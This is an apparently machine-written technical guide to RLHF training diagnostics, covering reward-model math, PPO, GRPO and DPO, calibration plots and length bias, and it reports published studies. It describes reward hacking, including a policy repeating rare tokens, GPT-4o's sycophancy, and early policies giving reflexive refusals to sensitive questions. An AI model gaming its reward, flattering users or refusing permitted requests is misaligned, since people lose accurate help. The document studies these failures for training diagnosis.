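# Diagnostic plots for reward-model and policy-optimisation training in reinforcement learning from human feedback

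## How a reward model and a policy are trained, and how the training fails

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model towards the answers people prefer, for tasks where nobody can write down what makes an answer good. It has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example exchanges so that it follows instructions. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In this last stage the language model is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. An action here is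 a response, or one token of it (a word or piece of a word).

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used about 10,000 examples for the first stage, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the policy, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Later recipes run more rounds. Many also add a stage in which an automatic checker replaces the reward model, for example by testing whether the final answer to a maths problem is right. That stage uses the same optimisers and most of the same plots, and much of the recent evidence about those plots comes from it. It has no learned model of human preference that could be wrong, but the checker can have loopholes.

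The main metric for a reward model is how often it picks the response that people picked, and for a policy it is the average score the reward model gives its responses. Either metric can improve while the model being trained gets worse, so people who run this training also watch other curves.

### From comparisons to a score

The reward model is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned language model with a small extra layer, which turns the model's internal state at the last token of a response into a single number. People supply no such numbers, only choices. The bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

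$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the score and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of 1 predicts that 73% of choices will go to the higher-scoring response, and a lead of 2 predicts 88%. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising the average of

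$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over all pairs, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. A pair with equal scores costs 0.69. A lead of 2 for the chosen response costs 0.13, and a lead of 2 for the rejected one costs 2.13, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. Most developers make a single pass over the comparisons, Lambert notes, because further passes tend to overfit.

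Since the formula uses only differences between scores, adding 10 to every score does not change the result. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and an average reward of 3 under one reward model is not comparable with an average of 3 under another. OpenAI's first RLHF code, from 2019, normalised the scores to address this. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of that code by Hugging Face, a company that maintains open-source training software, describes the procedure. It samples responses from the pretrained model, measures the mean and spread of their scores, then shifts and rescales the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1. A score of 2 is then two standard deviations above the pretrained model's average.

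The formula also converts differences in reward into probabilities. If one response scores 2 points higher than another, the reward model predicts that about 88 in 100 people will prefer it, and new comparisons can test that prediction. A model can rank nearly every pair correctly and still give probabilities that are far off.

### The penalised reward and KL divergence

Left alone with the reward model, an optimiser would push the policy towards whatever scores highest, sensible or not. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from the starting point:

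$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The policy under training is $\pi_\theta$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

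$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is the average, over outputs sampled from $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under $P$ to its probability under $Q$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, because the order of the distributions matters. If $P$ splits two options 90 to 10 and $Q$ splits them evenly, the divergence is 0.37 nats from $P$ to $Q$ and 0.51 nats from $Q$ to $P$. The penalty above puts the policy first, so it is heaviest where the policy often produces text that was very improbable under the reference.

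Nobody can sum over every possible response, so the trainer estimates the divergence from the responses it has sampled, and more than one estimator is in use. The plainest adds up differences in log-probability, token by token. With that estimate, the penalised reward for a freshly sampled response is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \sum_t \Big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

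where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ everything before it. The default price in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, part of the documentation for the company's TRL training library, is $\beta = 0.05$. At that price a response whose log-probabilities differ from the reference by 20 nats in total gives up one point of reward.

### Proximal policy optimisation

Early RLHF work relied on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeats one cycle for each batch of prompts. The policy samples a response to every prompt, and the trainer stores the probability of each token. The reward model then scores each finished response. The trainer subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token and adds the reward model's score at the last token.

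To estimate how much each token contributed to the reward, PPO trains an additional network, the value function, which is typically as large as the policy. At each token, it predicts the penalised reward still to come. In its simplest form, the advantage $A_t$ is the reward that followed minus the value function's prediction, so a positive advantage means the token turned out better than expected. Most implementations use a smoother version, generalised advantage estimation, which blends prediction errors over several steps.

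The trainer then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. It does so through the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and maximises the clipped objective

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

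The old policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, is the snapshot that generated the current batch. The ratio starts at 1 and changes as the trainer takes further gradient steps on the same responses. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the usual setting. If the token's advantage is positive, the objective increases until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat beyond that; if the advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.08. The minimum in the formula makes the clipping one-sided, so if a token with a positive advantage falls below 0.08, its gradient still pushes the probability back up. Clipping removes only that token's own contribution to the gradient. Because all tokens share the same weights, updates from other tokens can still move its ratio further past the limit.

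The reference policy and the old policy are easy to confuse. The reference never changes during a run, so the divergence from it measures how far the policy has moved in total. The trainer replaces the old policy with every batch, so the ratio measures only the most recent change. A policy can therefore move far from the reference over many batches without ever changing enough in one batch to be clipped. TRL logs one KL figure against the reference and another between successive policies, and Hugging Face warns that they are not the same. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, another page of the TRL documentation, confuses the two policies when it describes clipping as a limit on deviation from "the reference policy" beside a formula that divides by the old one.

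### Two shorter routes

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, drops the value function. The policy samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, and each response competes with its siblings:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of response $i$ receives the same advantage. GRPO keeps the clipped ratio but moves the KL penalty, where there is one, from the reward to the loss. If all the responses in a group get the same score, their advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes a group whose scores differ by hundredths count as much as one whose scores differ by whole points. When the scores come from a learned reward model, differences of hundredths may well be noise.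 TRL sets $\beta$ to 0 by default for GRPO, which removes the KL penalty. Hugging Face justifies this by citing studies that found the penalty inessential, but those studies trained reasoning models on automatically checkable answers, so they don't support using the same default with a learned reward model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. The penalised objective has a known best solution, in which each response has its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solved for the reward, this reads

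$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

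Training uses the recorded pairs and samples no new responses, so there is no old policy and nothing to clip. Each term inside the brackets is an implicit reward. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* reports that the margin between them usually widens because the rejected response becomes less likely, rather than because the chosen one becomes more likely. The margin can therefore grow while both responses become less likely.

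### What goes wrong

A failed reinforcement-learning run typically costs three to five times as much as a failed fine-tuning run, much of it in people's time for diagnosis, by the estimate of von Csefalvay (2025), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, a practitioner's guide to these metrics. The plots exist to catch seven failures early:

- A miscalibrated reward model predicts preference rates that differ from the rates at which people actually choose.
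- Length exploitation occurs when the policy makes its answers longer, or sometimes shorter, because length earns score and not because the answers improve.
- Over-optimisation sets in when the proxy reward (the score that training maximises) still rises while the gold reward (a more trusted measure, such as human judgement) falls.
- Collapse into one pattern leaves the policy giving much the same response, or the same template, whatever the prompt.
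- Oversized updates change the policy so much within one batch that the responses it is learning from no longer resemble what it would write.
- Training–inference mismatch means that the software that samples responses and the software that computes updates assign different probabilities to the same token under the same weights.
- Loss of entropy is a narrowing of the next-token probabilities towards near-certainty, after which the policy hardly tries anything new.

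A plot of scores on held-out data can reveal overfitting but may miss over-optimisation. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on held-out ones. An over-optimised policy may score just as well on prompts it has never seen, because it has become better at earning reward from the reward model, but its score no longer reflects what people want. Lambert gives the example of a policy that repeats rare tokens because of a quirk in how the reward model learned to score them. This is reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the reward. Milder cases are harder to spot. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet. Preference data that favours supportive answers over accurate ones can reinforce such behaviour. Lambert considers over-optimisation unavoidable in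 RLHF, since the reward is always a learned approximation.

Training–inference mismatch arises because sampling software is built for speed and training software for numerical precision. Their probabilities differ slightly even when the mathematics is identical, so the policy is updated on responses from a slightly different policy. Bugs can have a similar effect. When Hugging Face rebuilt the 2019 code, an informal test left out the step that divides the model's raw outputs by the sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the sampling is) before computing probabilities. The error showed up on the KL plot, where the divergence rose faster than expected, and performance deteriorated.

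### What a training library records

TRL logs several dozen quantities by default. The table groups the main ones by where they come from, because what we can learn from a quantity depends on its origin. The reward-model row follows Mintlify's *reward trainer*, a guide to TRL on a third-party site, and the other rows follow TRL's own documentation.

| Training | From the proxy reward | From the policy's probabilities | From an independent judge |
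|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Loss, accuracy, margin; mean, lowest and highest score | None | None |
| PPO | Mean score, value-function loss | KL to the reference, KL between successive policies, KL penalty, clip fraction, mean and variance of the ratio, two entropy measures | None |
| GRPO | Mean and spread of rewards, share of samples from groups with identical scores | Entropy, clip fractions at each bound, KL to the reference if $\beta$ is not 0 | None |
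| DPO | None | Implicit rewards, their margin and accuracy, log-probabilities, entropy | None |

A few counts fall outside these columns. GRPO runs record the mean, minimum and maximum response length and the share of responses that hit the length limit, and PPO runs count end-of-text tokens. The accuracy figures for reward models and DPO do measure agreement with human choices, but these are the same choices the model is trained to fit, unless the user holds out some comparisons.

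In GRPO runs, the library sets $\beta$ to 0 by default and does not log the policy's divergence from the reference at that setting. A user who wants to know how far the policy has drifted has to enable that logging.

PPO runs also log the score minus the KL penalty. Hugging Face's documentation calls this figure the ultimate objective of the training and says it should keep rising if training is going well, but it also rises when a run is over-optimising. The sign of the penalty's own curve depends on the convention used. The documentation defines the penalty as a positive amount to subtract, while von Csefalvay describes a negative amount to add, which gives the same total.

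The last column is empty throughout. To check that its PPO code worked, Hugging Face trained a model of about a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then used GPT-4o mini to judge the summaries. The trained model achieved a preference rate of 64.7%, compared with 33.0% for the model it started from. This comparison was not part of the training log, and a user has to set up an equivalent one for each new run. Language-model judges can also favour longer answers. Lambert reports that two public leaderboards that rely on such judges, AlpacaEval and WildBench, had to introduce corrections for length after developers found that wordier models won. A judge with this bias may give high scores to the same padding that the reward model wrongly rewarded.

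By default, the PPO trainer also prints a few sample responses with their scores ten times in a run, so someone can read them. As another outside check, Lambert recommends a fixed set of benchmarks whose scores this kind of training barely changes, such as tests of factual knowledge. A drop of 10 to 20 points on those benchmarks usually means that the setup is broken.

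## Calibration plots for reward models

A calibration plot compares the preference rates a reward model predicts with the rates at which people actually choose. It is the first plot a run can produce, because it needs only the finished reward model and some comparisons kept out of its training. The accuracy and held-out loss in the standard training log cannot replace it. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two responses' scores. The held-out loss depends on that gap, but a high loss can come from wrong rankings or from correct rankings with score gaps of the wrong size, and the loss alone does not show which.

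### Building the plot

The reward model scores both responses in each held-out pair, and the pairs are grouped into bins by the gap between the higher and lower scores. The plot shows this gap on the horizontal axis and, on the vertical axis, how often people preferred the higher-scored response in each bin. The reference curve is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model.

If the points lie on the curve, people agree with the reward model as often as its scores predict. If the points lie below the curve, people agree with the model less often than predicted, and the model is called over-confident. An under-confident model has points above the curve.

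The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number. It is the average distance between predicted and observed rates, with each bin weighted by its share of the pairs:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,o_m - p_m\big|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $n_m$ the number of pairs in bin $m$, $n$ the total, $o_m$ the observed rate and $p_m$ the average predicted rate. An invented example with three bins:

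| Score gap | Share of pairs | Predicted rate | Observed rate | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 82% | 72% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 95% | 80% | 0.03 |

Over all pairs, this reward model predicts that people will agree with it 75% of the time, but they agree only 68% of the time. The calibration error is about 0.07. Half of the pairs have small score gaps and contribute only 0.01 of this error, and the rest comes from pairs with larger gaps. Errors at large gaps are a problem because the optimiser pushes the policy towards responses that score much higher than its earlier ones.

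Halving every score would cut the error to about 0.03 without changing any rankings. Some error would remain because the observed rates level off faster than a logistic curve. Scores that are too large by a constant factor are also fairly harmless in policy training. In the penalised objective, halving the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the KL coefficient $\beta$, so a developer who tunes $\beta$ has already compensated for the scale. In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor in the reward part of the update. Errors that vary with the gap or with the type of prompt are more serious because no single setting can correct them.

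Many papers make the same comparison with a reliability diagram, which has the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis, so a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first, and if each pair enters the diagram once in that order, the observed frequency is 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models from ETH Zurich, avoids this by entering each pair twice, once in each order and with opposite labels. The diagram is then symmetric about its centre, and its upper half carries the same information as the plot of score gaps. An over-confident model gives a line flatter than the diagonal, and an under-confident one gives an S-shape.

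Small bins make either version noisy. Suppose the true rate in every bin is 70% and the reward model predicts exactly that. With 25 pairs per bin, the observed rates would differ from the prediction by about 7 percentage points on average by chance alone, so a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of 0.07, as large as the one in the table. With 1,000 pairs per bin, the error falls to about 0.01. An error value is therefore hard to interpret without the number of pairs and bins, and each point on the plot needs an error bar.

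### Measurements from 2022 to 2026

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes an early detailed calibration study of language-model rewards. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, had crowdworkers talk with language models and choose between two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, workers picked the more helpful response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour from the model and picked the more harmful response. The team trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and held back 35% of the comparisons for the calibration analysis, instead of their usual 5%, to get steadier statistics.

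Models trained and tested on helpfulness data alone followed the logistic curve very closely, while those trained on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. Bai and colleagues concluded that the scores could serve as a reward and predict how often people will prefer one model to another, as long as the policy's responses score within the range they had tested.

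Workers also marked how strong each preference was, and the team dropped every pair with the weakest marking, so the plots cover only fairly clear preferences. If near-ties were included, people would presumably agree with the reward models' scores less often, and the same models would look overconfident.

Later measurements mostly use public benchmarks. *RewardUQ* trained reward models on top of Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, using about 62,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, an AI-labelled dataset. It then tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each have a better and a worse response. The calibration error stayed below 0.1 for every training method. The smaller models' predictions clustered around 50%, and they were slightly over-confident on the few pairs where they predicted a clear winner. An error just under 0.1 is not especially good, since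 the invented model in the table reached 0.07. *RewardUQ* chose its training settings from those with an error of at most 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, so part of the error on RewardBench may come from the change to unfamiliar data.

In May 2026, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of publicly available reward models on RewardBench 2, the benchmark's successor. Each prompt there has four responses, one of them correct. Bradley–Terry covers only pairs, so they used its extension to longer lists, the Plackett–Luce model. For Bradley–Terry scores $r_1$ to $r_4$ it gives

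$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}+e^{r_4}}$$

A softmax converts the scores for a prompt's four responses into probabilities, so scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0 become 76%, 10%, 10% and 4%. (The paper's appendix prints the formula without the exponentials, which are needed because scores can be negative.) Thies and colleagues pooled the probabilities from every prompt, sorted them into ten bins of equal width, and compared each bin's average probability with the share of its responses that were correct. They left out the benchmark's "Ties" category, where several answers can be right, and two models whose training method does not produce this type of score.

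Well-calibrated models also tended to rank high on the benchmark, though not always. The link between calibration and accuracy was strongest for safety prompts and for a category that tests whether a response stays on topic. It was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact constraints, such as a required format. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality in the first two categories varies by degrees, so a model's confidence can vary with it, whereas one small slip in mathematics makes the whole answer wrong.

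*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a larger improvement in tests of three 32-billion-parameter models on RewardBench. The baseline had 69.6% accuracy and 26.7% calibration error. The paper's method had 81.0% and 10.6%, and a refined version had 90.9% and 5.2%. These calibration errors are for the predicted probability that a response is bad, normal or good, so they are not comparable with those measured on pairs of responses.

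Accuracy and calibration rise together partly because of arithmetic. A reward model that picks the right response in 91% of pairs can't overstate its success rate by more than 9 points, even if it is certain every time. High accuracy therefore limits over-confidence, but the model can still be very under-confident. Benchmarks also label each response as right or wrong, whereas a reward model trained on people's choices learns how often people disagree. If people pick the correct answer 80% of the time, a reward model that predicts 80% has learned its data perfectly but still looks under-confident on the benchmark.

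### Accuracy is not enough

A reward model can rank responses accurately and still be poorly calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. For example, two hypothetical models both give every pair of responses a score gap of 0.2, which predicts that people will prefer the higher-scored response 55% of the time. The first model scores the preferred response higher in 90% of pairs, so it ranks very well but has a calibration error of 0.35. The second does so in 55% of pairs, so its calibration error is zero, but it is hardly better than a coin toss. On RewardBench 2, a model that gave each of the four responses a probability of 25% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

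Accuracy also depends on the pairs being compared. For *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model on English comparisons released by Anthropic and another on Chinese comparisons they had commissioned. The Chinese model was more accurate. According to them, this was because the two responses in a Chinese pair usually differed clearly in quality, while many English pairs were close.

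The same experiment suggests a risk in stopping training early. Training ran for 1,000 steps, slightly more than one pass through the data. After 200 steps, accuracy had almost stopped improving and was comparable to its level after a full pass. But when Zheng and colleagues started PPO from the 200-step reward model, the results were unsatisfactory, and they concluded that accuracy alone is not a sufficient criterion. The experiment doesn't show what the 200-step model lacked. The reward model also supplied the value function's starting weights, so the weakness could lie in the rewards or in the value estimates.

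Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify one property that accuracy ignores. Reward variance measures how far apart the scores lie when the policy answers the same prompt several times:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

If the policy's likely responses all score about the same, the objective is nearly flat and the gradient is small. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance of the policy's rewards to the power of −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. The result holds for both the proxy reward and the gold reward.

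A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly if its scores lie close together, while a much less accurate model with more widely spaced scores trains it faster. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because the same reward model may give widely spaced scores to the typical responses of one policy and nearly equal scores to those of another. The proofs of both results assume exact gradients and a simplified policy in which every possible response has its own adjustable probability. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some of them, training on a proxy reward with higher variance gave better results than training directly on the ground-truth reward that the proxy was meant to imitate.

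Wide spacing between scores does not by itself make a reward model better. Multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies their variance by 100 but adds no information, so Razin and colleagues normalise the scores before comparing models. Low accuracy is still dangerous even when scores are widely spaced, because the policy may quickly learn to produce responses that people dislike. If a reward model is stopped after a fifth of its training, its scores may not yet be far apart. That would fit the result of Zheng and colleagues, but it is a guess.

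Before starting a run, it is useful to sample several responses per prompt from the starting policy and plot the score gaps between them. The calibration plot shows how common each gap is among held-out pairs, which often come from other models. If nearly all the gaps between the starting policy's responses are among the smallest on that plot, training may be slow, even if the plot looks good.

### After the policy has moved

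Reinforcement learning changes which responses the reward model scores. Held-out comparisons use responses from the models that produced the original data, while the policy soon produces responses that score higher than most of them. Bai and colleagues examined this upper range by keeping only the pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold. The reward model's accuracy fell as they raised the threshold.

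They give three reasons for the lower accuracy on high-scoring pairs: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contains fewer of them, and two responses that both score highly tend to have similar scores. Only the first two reflect a weakness in the reward model. The third would lower accuracy even under perfect calibration, because small score gaps correspond to predicted preference rates near 50%. To separate these causes, one can compare the average predicted rate for the high-scoring pairs with the observed rate. If the two agree, the reward model is still calibrated on these pairs, and the smaller score gaps account for the lower accuracy.

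Newer data showed the same decline. The team's final reward model was 74% accurate on pairs from the initial language models. It was 70% accurate on pairs where the system had written several responses and shown the worker the one an earlier reward model scored highest, and 67% accurate on pairs from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

A histogram of scores shows how far a policy has moved into this range. Bai and colleagues plotted the scores of all responses in their comparison data, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, alongside the average score of a 52-billion-parameter policy during training. On helpfulness prompts, the policy's average stayed within the bulk of the comparison data, but on harmlessness prompts it rose into the upper tail, where the reward model had few training examples.

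The policies' behaviour matched the plot. At that stage of the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to their data collection, in which workers always picked the more harmful response. Conversations therefore moved towards bad behaviour, and the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. A simple refusal received a very high score. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. The team also recommended asking workers to pick the best response instead of the worst.

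An easy check during a run is to count the policy's responses that score above the 99th percentile of the comparison data. A well-behaved policy will also raise this count, so a high count shows only that the calibration plot no longer covers the policy's scores. A low count doesn't rule out a problem, because a response can be quite unlike the comparison data and still receive an average score.

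Bai and colleagues also checked the reward model's predictions against new human choices. Crowdworkers compared snapshots of the policy from different points in training, and the reward model substantially overestimated how much they would prefer the later ones. Part of the error arose because the policy added one reply to a conversation written by other models during training, whereas the competing snapshots wrote all the replies in the test. When the team scored the test conversations instead, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared.

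Another possible cause is that score gaps do not add up. If A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2, then A leads C by 4, which predicts that 98% of people will prefer A to C. Both smaller gaps can be perfectly calibrated while the true figure for A against C is lower. Training raises the policy's score in many small steps, so its total lead over the starting model can exceed any gap that the calibration plot covers. The last possible cause is an error in the reward model itself, which may rate the policy's responses higher than people do. The team tested whether the size of the scores was to blame by counting only which response scored higher. This made little difference, so rescaling the scores would not have fixed the problem.

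As a remedy, Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons from the latest policy roughly every week, added them to the old data and retrained the reward model. Such comparisons can also be used to draw an up-to-date calibration plot. A few hundred pairs are enough to reveal a large calibration error but not a small one.

The 2026 benchmark studies do not establish how well reward models stay calibrated during policy training. *RewardUQ* deliberately tests reward models outside reinforcement learning, and Thies and colleagues leave the effect of calibration on fine-tuning to future work.

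*RewardUQ* examines a technique meant for unfamiliar responses, in which the reward model gives a range instead of a single score. One common version trains several small scoring layers on top of the same language model and takes their disagreement as the uncertainty. A trainer can then lower the reward of responses on which the layers disagree. Because the zero of the reward scale is arbitrary, two layers that rank all responses identically can still differ by a constant and appear to disagree. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a term to the loss that keeps each layer's scores centred on zero. On RewardBench, observed preference rates rarely fell outside the predicted ranges, with an average overshoot below 0.01. However, a range from 0% to 100% would always contain the observed rate, so the overshoot should be reported alongside how often the ranges are narrow enough to show which response is preferred.

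### Errors the plot leaves out

A calibration plot that pools all prompts can hide opposite errors in different categories. Suppose the pairs with a gap of 1.5 are half safety prompts and half mathematics prompts, and people agree with the higher score 95% of the time on safety and 69% on mathematics. The combined rate is 82%, exactly as predicted, even though the reward model is underconfident on safety and overconfident on mathematics. Thies and colleagues found differences between categories, so it is worth drawing a separate plot for each one.

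Rare errors are harder to catch. If the reward model badly overrates a phrase that appears in one of 1,000 held-out pairs, the error adds at most 0.001 to the calibration error, but optimisation can train the policy to use that phrase in every response. The largest disagreements between the reward model and the labels are therefore worth reading one by one.

Bai and colleagues did this with a separate set of comparisons designed to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Their 52-billion-parameter model was confidently wrong on three of them. In each case the better response admitted ignorance, and the worse one was fluent, detailed and misleading. In the worst example, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One response admits ignorance and the other explains the electoral college with wrong numbers, but the reward model scored the second much higher. Bai and colleagues note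 that these examples may have been unusually hard for the reward model, because people wrote the responses and it had been trained only on machine-written text.

Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary held-out data. Their English reward model gave higher scores to answers that sounded helpful but contained false information than to honest admissions of not knowing enough. For a prompt requesting a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish, it scored a response that wrongly described the dish as a kind of porridge above one that asked for more details. Their Chinese model's worst mistakes also involved invented facts, usually in the longer of the two responses.

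A calibration plot built from labellers' choices cannot reveal the labellers' own errors. Anthropic instructed its crowdworkers to reward honesty but did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred responses with web links that did not work. A reward model that predicts this preference at exactly the right rate is perfectly calibrated and teaches the policy to invent links. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A second set of labels from people with more time or expertise, even for a few hundred pairs, makes it possible to plot the reward model's calibration against judgements other than the original workers'.

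## Scatter plots of reward against response length

A reward model can match people's choices fairly well by using a shortcut, the best-known being response length. A scatter plot of reward against length shows how closely the two are related. Each point is one response, with its length in tokens on the horizontal axis and its score on the vertical axis. The starting policy and each later checkpoint have their own colour. Every checkpoint should answer the same prompts several times, and the same reward model should score all the responses.

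Large clouds of points are hard to read, so researchers usually divide the length axis into bins of 20 or 25 tokens and draw a line through the average score in each bin. Comparing lines from earlier and later in training helps explain a rise in average reward. If the later responses are longer but fall on roughly the same line, the policy has gained reward by writing more. If the later line is above the earlier one, responses of the same length now score higher.

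### Correlation within and across prompts

A correlation coefficient reduces the cloud to one number between −1 and 1. Pearson's version measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's version uses ranks, so a curve that keeps rising also counts as a perfect correlation. Both can mislead when they pool responses to different prompts, as in this invented example:

| Prompt | Lengths (tokens) | Scores | Correlation |
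|---|---|---|---|
| Name a country's capital | 20, 40, 60 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | −1 |
| Explain how vaccines work | 220, 240, 260 | 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 | −1 |
| Both together | 20 to 260 | 0.8 to 3.2 | +0.95 |

Within each prompt, the shorter response always scores higher. The pooled correlation is strongly positive only because the prompt that needs long answers also gets higher scores. An optimiser trained on these scores would shorten the responses, although a reader of the pooled plot would expect it to lengthen them.

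The pooled correlation between reward and length can differ from the correlation within each prompt because neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor GRPO compares scores across prompts. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt affects neither, but it can greatly change the pooled correlation and even reverse its sign. The within-prompt correlation is therefore the better guide to whether optimisation will make responses longer or shorter. The pooled correlation is still worth computing because a handful of responses to one prompt often have similar lengths, and the policy may move well outside that range.

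If length has no effect on reward, the correlation between them across eight responses to a prompt still has a standard deviation of about 0.38 by chance. Averaging the correlations over 200 prompts reduces this to about 0.03.

### The 2023 experiments

The comparison of rewards within length bins comes from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons:

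- WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange, ranked by upvotes.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of assistant replies. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, with an instruction that made one of them worse.

They then split the reward gained in training into a part that came from longer responses and a part that did not. The second part, the non-length gain, is

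$$\mathrm{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{before}}\big)$$

where $\bar r_b$ is the average score in length bin $b$, $n_b$ the number of responses in that bin from both policies together, and $n$ the total. Suppose 80% of responses start in a short bin that scores 0 and 20% in a long bin that scores 1. If training reverses these shares and adds 0.1 to each bin's score, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The non-length gain is only 0.1, or 14% of the total.

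| Dataset | Mean length before and after | Total gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

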